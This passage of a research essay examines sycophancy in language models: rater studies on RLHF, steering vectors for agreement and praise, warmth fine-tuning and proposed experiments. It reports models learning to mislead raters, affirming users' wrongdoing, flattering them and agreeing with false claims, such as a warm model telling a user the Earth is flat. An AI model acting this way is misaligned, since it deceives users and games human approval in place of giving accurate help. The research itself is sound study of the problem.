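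The size of the effect is also in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. The model in training received such a short extract that 86 to 88% of questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore do little to make its answers more accurate, though it could still make them more convincing.

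When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had stayed near 50%. They tested only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They consider it clear that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only how much ordinary training on paid annotators' judgments leads models to do so.

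Their criticism is about what training did to the models, so it doesn't affect the finding that raters approved 30 to 47% of wrong answers *before* RLHF, even though they were paid for accuracy. Raters who compare chatbot answers in a hurry, with no reward for being right, are unlikely to do better.

### When no fact is in dispute

Whether raters can check a reply matters much less in personal conflicts, because there is no reference answer. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* compared replies that affirmed a person's conduct with replies that disapproved of it. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns.

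Participants rated the affirming replies higher in quality by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, an increase of roughly 9 to 15%. In the first and third experiments, they also reported 6 to 9% more trust and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. A rough conversion from the published confidence intervals suggests that a randomly chosen affirming reply would get a higher rating than a disapproving one about 60% of the time, close to the 62% in the earlier example.

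Three findings complicate the obvious explanation that people gave sycophantic models higher quality ratings because they enjoyed being supported. A warm, humanlike style did not significantly raise the ratings, so people were responding to the verdict rather than the tone. The increase in ratings was smallest in the third experiment, where participants had the most at stake, though that experiment also differed in other ways. Participants also often called the sycophantic models "objective," "fair" or "honest." *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes similar earlier findings that people rated sycophantic models as less biased.

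People who think they behaved well will regard a reply that agrees with them as accurate, whether or not they enjoy reading it. Shared belief can therefore affect ratings even when no fact is in dispute, because the belief is about the rater's own conduct. Researchers could separate the effects of belief and pleasure by recruiting people who already think they were at fault. These people should still prefer the affirming reply if pleasure drives the ratings, but the critical one if belief does.

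The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants often read "neutral" replies as affirming. The difference in ratings could therefore come from disliking criticism as much as from liking support.

### Lay raters, experts and users

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked people other than the user to judge emotional support. GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Compared with the default replies, the friend replies more often endorsed the poster's view of events and of who was to blame, and the therapist replies did so less often.

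Lay raters nevertheless found the different kinds of reply about equally helpful and desirable. When their judgments were combined by majority vote, they detected only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, and correctly judged 86% of the other replies to contain none. At those rates, lay raters would detect less than half of any real difference in how often two kinds of reply contain endorsements. For example, if 40% of friend replies and 20% of therapist replies contained one, lay raters would flag 32% and 23%.

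These raters don't seem to have rewarded endorsement, which a general taste for kindness would have led them to do. They mostly overlooked it, so their labels would do little to discourage it either. Clinical training evidently helps people notice an endorsement, and two AI judges largely agreed with the trained raters. But expert raters who notice an endorsement may not disapprove of it, so a developer would still have to tell them how much it should count against a reply.

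Users judging answers to their own questions may behave differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sorted their comparisons by how much harm a wrong answer could do. From low to high stakes, the margin in favor of the more agreeable response rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the user.

Raters' inability to check answers doesn't easily explain why higher stakes would have opposite effects in the two datasets. Real users may want support most, or hold their beliefs most firmly, when a lot depends on the answer. Crowdworkers have nothing at stake and may become more careful. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

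Part of the apparent preference for agreement is also reasonable. In Chatbot Arena, preferred responses were 2.0 points more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately, but 4.1 points less likely to push back inappropriately. Users evidently disliked being wrongly contradicted, and a model should learn from that.

One breakdown contradicts the flattery explanation. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the margin for the more agreeable response was +10.1% when the user's factual claim was false, but −14.2% when the user had expressed a debatable view of themselves, which is where flattery should work best. These annotators seem to have been fooled, or mistaken themselves, more than flattered. But each figure is based on only about a hundred original choices. The three AI graders were also unreliable. Any two of them agreed on which response was more validating, or that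 neither was, in only 54 to 61% of response pairs.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Each of these studies either fails to separate at least two causes or leaves out the user's view. A better experiment would independently vary who wrote the prompt, whether the rater shares its mistaken belief, and whether the rater can check the answer.

Researchers would first ask raters whether they believe various claims, including some common misconceptions. Some raters would then judge answers to prompts they had written, and others would judge answers to those same prompts without knowing the writers. The researchers would also ask some writers to express a view they don't hold, and tell them that the view was assigned. Half of the raters in each group would also receive a reliable source that settles the question.

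Each rater would choose between an answer that agrees and a correction of the same length, warmth and detail. Models can write both. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a user repeatedly backed a wrong answer, and an objective persona finished with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one.

The table shows how often the agreeing answer would win if only one cause were at work, under these assumptions:

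- **Loyalty to a belief.** Raters choose the answer that matches their belief 90% of the time. The source changes the minds of half of those who hold the misconception, and convinces everyone who had no view.
- **Pleasure at support.** Raters choose the agreeing answer 75% of the time if they wrote the prompt and meant it. Otherwise they choose at random.
- **Inability to check.** Raters want only the truth. They follow the source if they have one and their own belief if they don't, in either case 90% of the time. With neither, they side with a stranger who states a view 70% of the time, but they give no weight to a view they were assigned.

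| Who wrote the prompt | Rater's initial belief | Source | Loyalty to a belief | Pleasure at support | Inability to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater | Shares the mistake | No | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| The rater | Shares the mistake | Yes | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| The rater | None | No | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The rater | None | Yes | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| A stranger | Shares the mistake | No | 90% | 50% | 90% |
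| A stranger | Shares the mistake | Yes | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| A stranger | None | No | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| A stranger | None | Yes | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The percentages are illustrative, but each cause can be identified by its pattern. Among raters who share the mistake, who wrote the prompt affects the ratings only if raters enjoy support. Giving raters a source sharply reduces their preference for the agreeing answer if they only lacked information, reduces it less if they are loyal to their beliefs, and has no effect if they enjoy support. Raters with no view and no source favor the agreeing answer only if they take a stranger's word as evidence. In the last row, raters have a source but no stake or prior belief, so a clear majority for the agreeing answer would suggest kindness toward strangers.

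Real raters will have mixed motives, so researchers would estimate the size of each effect from the differences between rows. After raters read the source, researchers should also ask them again what they believe, since a rater who rejects the source and chooses the false answer is still being sincere.

Each pair of answers should also appear under a neutral version of the question. Raters who had relied on a stranger's word would then have no reason to prefer the false answer. If raters with no prior belief still preferred it, the answer itself would be persuading them, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

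The same labels could train separate reward models for prompt writers and strangers, which would test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about author-coupled labeling. This would require a modest amount of labeling. Detecting a difference of six percentage points between two rows, about the largest effect of any feature in the regression, takes roughly 1,100 independent judgments per row. All eight rows would need about 9,000 judgments, or about 18,000 with the neutral versions.

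## Whether one trait lies behind all the forms

If an assistant plays a single agreeable character, its forms of sycophancy should rise and fall together, and training that encourages one form should strengthen the others. The forms should vary independently if each comes from its own bias in the reward, and a developer could then remove the flattery without changing the deference.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

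*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* looks for a shared mechanism inside models. The researchers used questions about sums and simple facts that the model answered correctly when the user stated no view. They varied whether the user's claim was true and, independently, whether the answer contained praise such as "You are brilliant." They computed directions in the model's activations for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, using the same kind of subtraction that produces persona vectors.

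In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, though it rose somewhat after layer 30. The model seems to encode first that an answer agrees with the user, and only later whether the claim is false. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement at every layer.

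The researchers then steered models along each direction. The table shows the average percentage-point change in the steered behavior, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviors in parentheses.

| Model | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
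| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The steered behavior always changed at least three times as much as the others. But in Llama, steering praise changed one kind of agreement by 7.9 points, more than agreement with false claims changed when it was steered directly. These are absolute values, so they don't show whether agreement rose or fell.

The separation also held on harder questions about popular misconceptions, where about half of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with misinformation from the user. Steering praise had no measurable effect on agreement there.

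This is good evidence against a single internal mechanism for sycophancy, but the experiment's design made separate directions easy to find. The researchers added the praise to the answers themselves and counted it as sycophantic whether or not the user deserved it. The resulting direction may represent complimentary wording, which could easily be separate from a judgment about a sum. The researchers did not look for directions for emotional validation, which might be closer to sycophantic agreement.

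Other researchers have steered sycophancy as a whole with one vector. Both results can be true, because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each form and can shift several forms at once.

### Directions that partly overlap

Gupta and colleagues computed directions for seven biases that misleading cues can cause. The cues included a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, misleading worked examples and a fabricated earlier answer from the model. Only the user's suggestion tests deference. The researchers left out "Are you sure?" because its format did not suit their method. Their results therefore don't establish how deference relates to capitulation, which base models showed much less readily in Yao and colleagues' tests.

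How much the directions overlapped depended on the model. In Qwen2.5, the directions for four of the biases, including the user's suggestion, were close together, with cosine similarities between 0.72 and 0.85. The same four overlapped only weakly in Gemma and Mistral, and in Llama and OLMo they were not significantly closer to one another than to the other biases. A user's suggestion and a fabricated earlier answer both give the model an answer to stick to, but the similarity between their directions never exceeded 0.40, and in Llama it was −0.25.

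Subtracting a bias's direction while the model answers can bring back the correct answer. The researchers also tried this with the directions of other biases:

| Direction subtracted | Correct answers recovered, Llama | Correct answers recovered, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The bias's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another bias's | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

Even in Llama, where the four biases formed no distinct group, one bias's direction recovered nearly three quarters as many answers for another bias as that bias's own direction did. Biases with different directions can evidently still share much of their effect on the answer. But each bias's own direction worked best on average, so part of the effect is specific to each bias.

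### How separate directions can have one cause

Even fully separate directions could have a common cause in training. Write a model's tendency to agree with mistakes as A and its tendency to praise as P:

A = c + a

P = c + p

Here c is a general eagerness to please, a is specific to agreement, and p is specific to praise. Steering that changes only a will affect agreement but not praise, as in the Qwen experiments. Training that raises c will increase both.

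A reward can also strengthen two unrelated mechanisms at once. If raters like both agreement and compliments, training on their choices could make a model agree more and compliment more without giving it a general eagerness to please.

The steering experiments are therefore better evidence about how to fix sycophancy than about what causes it. Suppressing praise in a trained model probably won't fix its deference, whatever caused the two behaviors.

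### Training a model to be warm

Fine-tuning experiments are more informative about origins because they show what else changes when a model learns a new behavior. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to be warmer without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, with no approval signal.

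The warm models made more mistakes than the originals even when the user stated no view. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher when the user stated no view. Only the difference of about four points is sycophancy, since the other errors did not depend on the user's view.

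A change of character could explain both kinds of error, whereas a learned preference for agreement would not explain errors on questions where the user gave the model nothing to agree with. Warm models mostly kept their scores on tests of broad knowledge and math, so they had not simply forgotten the facts. But a character who sounds like a comforting friend may be less careful with facts than one who sounds like an expert. The gap also widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, which gives a comforting friend more reason to avoid unwelcome answers.

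Ibrahim and colleagues also tested several simpler explanations. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training had not weakened their safeguards in general. Fine-tuning three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies had effects ranging from a 3-point rise in error rates to a 13-point fall.

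According to the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the researchers made the cold replies by stripping the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes GPT-4o introduced while adding warmth should have carried over to both. They had also told GPT-4o to validate users' feelings and offer reassurance, so the training data already contained something close to social sycophancy. This is therefore a case of one form of sycophancy, validating feelings, spreading to another, deferring on facts. The 2026 version also reports early evidence that warm models affirmed users more when giving personal advice.

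### Why spread does not prove a character

The warm wording could have caused the errors directly. In one of the paper's examples, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat. The warm model's answer begins with sympathy and an assurance that the user is right, followed by agreement, the most likely continuation of such an opening. In another example, someone asks who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The answer from a warm version of Mistral Small begins with an apology for an earlier mix-up and an assurance that the user is absolutely right, then names the wrong politician. Researchers could test this explanation by making the original models begin their answers with the warm models' openings. If errors rose as much as they did in the warm models, the wording would be enough to explain them.

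Approval may also have played a part before the experiment, because all five models had already been through assistant training. Raters may have taught them to be agreeable in warm conversations, and warmth training would then bring out that existing tendency. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this possible. They also consider it possible that warmth and honesty already conflict in the human text models learn from. Repeating the experiment on a model with no preference training would help to separate these two explanations.

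Instructing the original models to be warm, without fine-tuning, also reduced accuracy, though less consistently. This could be because the models switched to a different character, but the effect of warm wording would explain it just as well.

Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, likewise found that fine-tuning a model on one flaw can shift its other traits. But they scored sycophancy as a single trait, so their results don't show whether one form of it leads to another.

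### Training against deference

If one trait lies behind all the forms, discouraging one form should reduce the others. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried to train away deference with claims built from 17 public language datasets. A typical prompt contained the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and a fictional professor agreed or disagreed at random. The correct answer depended only on the claim. The researchers removed claims that the model misjudged when the professor's opinion was left out, because training on those might only have taught it to answer at random.

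After this training, Flan-PaLM models agreed with users' opinions on survey questions 4.7 to 10.0% less often, although the training data contained no matters of opinion. The larger models also stopped endorsing obviously wrong sums when a user endorsed them, although the data contained no arithmetic. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead endorsed all the wrong sums.

The improvement was smaller on questions about philosophy and politics, whose format differed more from the training prompts. This suggests the models partly learned to ignore an opinion in a particular kind of prompt. The test with sums was also limited because every sum was false, so a model that had learned to contradict even users who were right would still have scored perfectly.

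Wei and colleagues found that resistance to a user's opinion can spread to new subjects. They did not test capitulation or praise, so their results don't show whether it also spreads to other forms of sycophancy.

### Whether the forms go together across models

A common trait should also mean that models showing more of one form tend to show more of the others. Tim Duffy's *Syco-bench* uses four tests to measure whether the same models side with the user over a friend, adopt the user's position, favor ideas attributed to the user, and play along with delusions. Duffy calls the relationships between the tests "generally weak" (quoted in *The emergence of multiple independent sycophancy benchmarks*, 2026) and suggests that either the tests capture fairly independent aspects of sycophancy or some of them measure it poorly.

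Weak correlations don't rule out a common trait. In the formula above, if a and p vary equally across models and independently of c, the correlation between agreement and praise is

var(c) / [var(c) + var(a)]

If a single trait, c, accounts for half of the variation in each behavior, the correlation between any two behaviors is 0.5. If 40% of the variation in test scores is noise, the measured correlation would fall to about 0.3. In a sample of a dozen models, chance alone often produces a correlation that large.

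*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) compared forms of sycophancy within individual answers. It counted praise as excessive when it exceeded what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability warranted. Excessive praise appeared in 15.1% of answers from GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

An existing measure of social sycophancy, which covers behavior such as validating users and accepting their framing, predicted excessive praise moderately well. It would score an answer with excessive praise higher than one without about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The topic may account for part of this link. Claude praised excessively in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of answers about chemistry, and answers to moral questions probably contain more validation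 too. The difference between topics also fits the view that training limits sycophancy when raters can check the answer.

People's impressions of chatbots show a similar partial link. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants' ratings of conversations formed three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (which includes flattery) and excitement. These factors correlated with each other at 0.27 to 0.62. But in the studies that established the scale, the researchers instructed some chatbots to agree and flatter and others to challenge the user, so the experiment itself helped to link agreement with flattery.

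Results from earlier sections are harder to reconcile with a single trait. In all three models that Yang and colleagues followed, supervised fine-tuning increased social sycophancy and agreement with users' opinions, but made the models less likely to give in to rebuttals backed by arguments. This drop may partly mean the models learned to give steadier answers, since the test had no neutral follow-up for comparison. In Sharma and colleagues' best-of-N experiment, stronger selection by one preference model made feedback follow users' opinions more closely but reduced deference on facts, which separate reward biases easily explain.

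Even a strong correlation between the forms of sycophancy across models would not prove that a character caused them. A developer could increase all of them through separate biases if its raters like several forms, or if it optimizes harder for their approval.

### Rewarding one form and measuring the rest

Researchers could test whether one trait lies behind all the forms by rewarding one form of sycophancy and measuring what happens to the others. They would start with several copies of a model that has had no preference training, and train each copy on pairs of answers that differ in only one form: unwarranted praise, deference, capitulation or validation. In the praise pairs, the user would state no view about any fact, and both answers would give the same information. A control copy would be rewarded for something irrelevant, such as using bullet points, to show how much the training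 procedure changes sycophancy by itself.

In the earlier persona example, praise training raises the weight on the people-pleaser from 30% to 72.6%. As before, the expert defers to mistaken users 5% of the time and the people-pleaser 80%. Suppose also that the expert gives unwarranted praise 10% of the time and the people-pleaser 70%, and that the expert capitulates 10% of the time and the people-pleaser 50%.

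| Form | Before training | After, with separate biases | After, with one character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise (rewarded) | 28% | 54% | 54% |
| Deference | 28% | 28% | 59% |
| Capitulation | 22% | 22% | 39% |

If separate biases cause the forms of sycophancy, only praise should increase. If the model has learned a character, deference should also roughly double, even though no training example involves a mistaken user.

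A spread from praise to deference would not by itself rule out other explanations, so it would be useful to train two more copies of the model. One would learn from the same praise pairs, but with prompts that ask for lavish compliments, a method called inoculation prompting. Deference should rise much less with this request if the model learns a character, whereas the request should make less difference if praise and deference simply share parameters.

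The other copy would be rewarded for answers that both praise users and correct their mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, which is to train models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give. If this copy praised users more but deferred to them less, developers could keep models friendly without the errors that now come with friendliness.

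The results might also fall between these predictions. Praise training might increase validation but leave deference and capitulation unchanged, while deference training might increase capitulation but not praise. That would suggest two traits, one affecting how the assistant treats people and the other how readily it gives up an answer.
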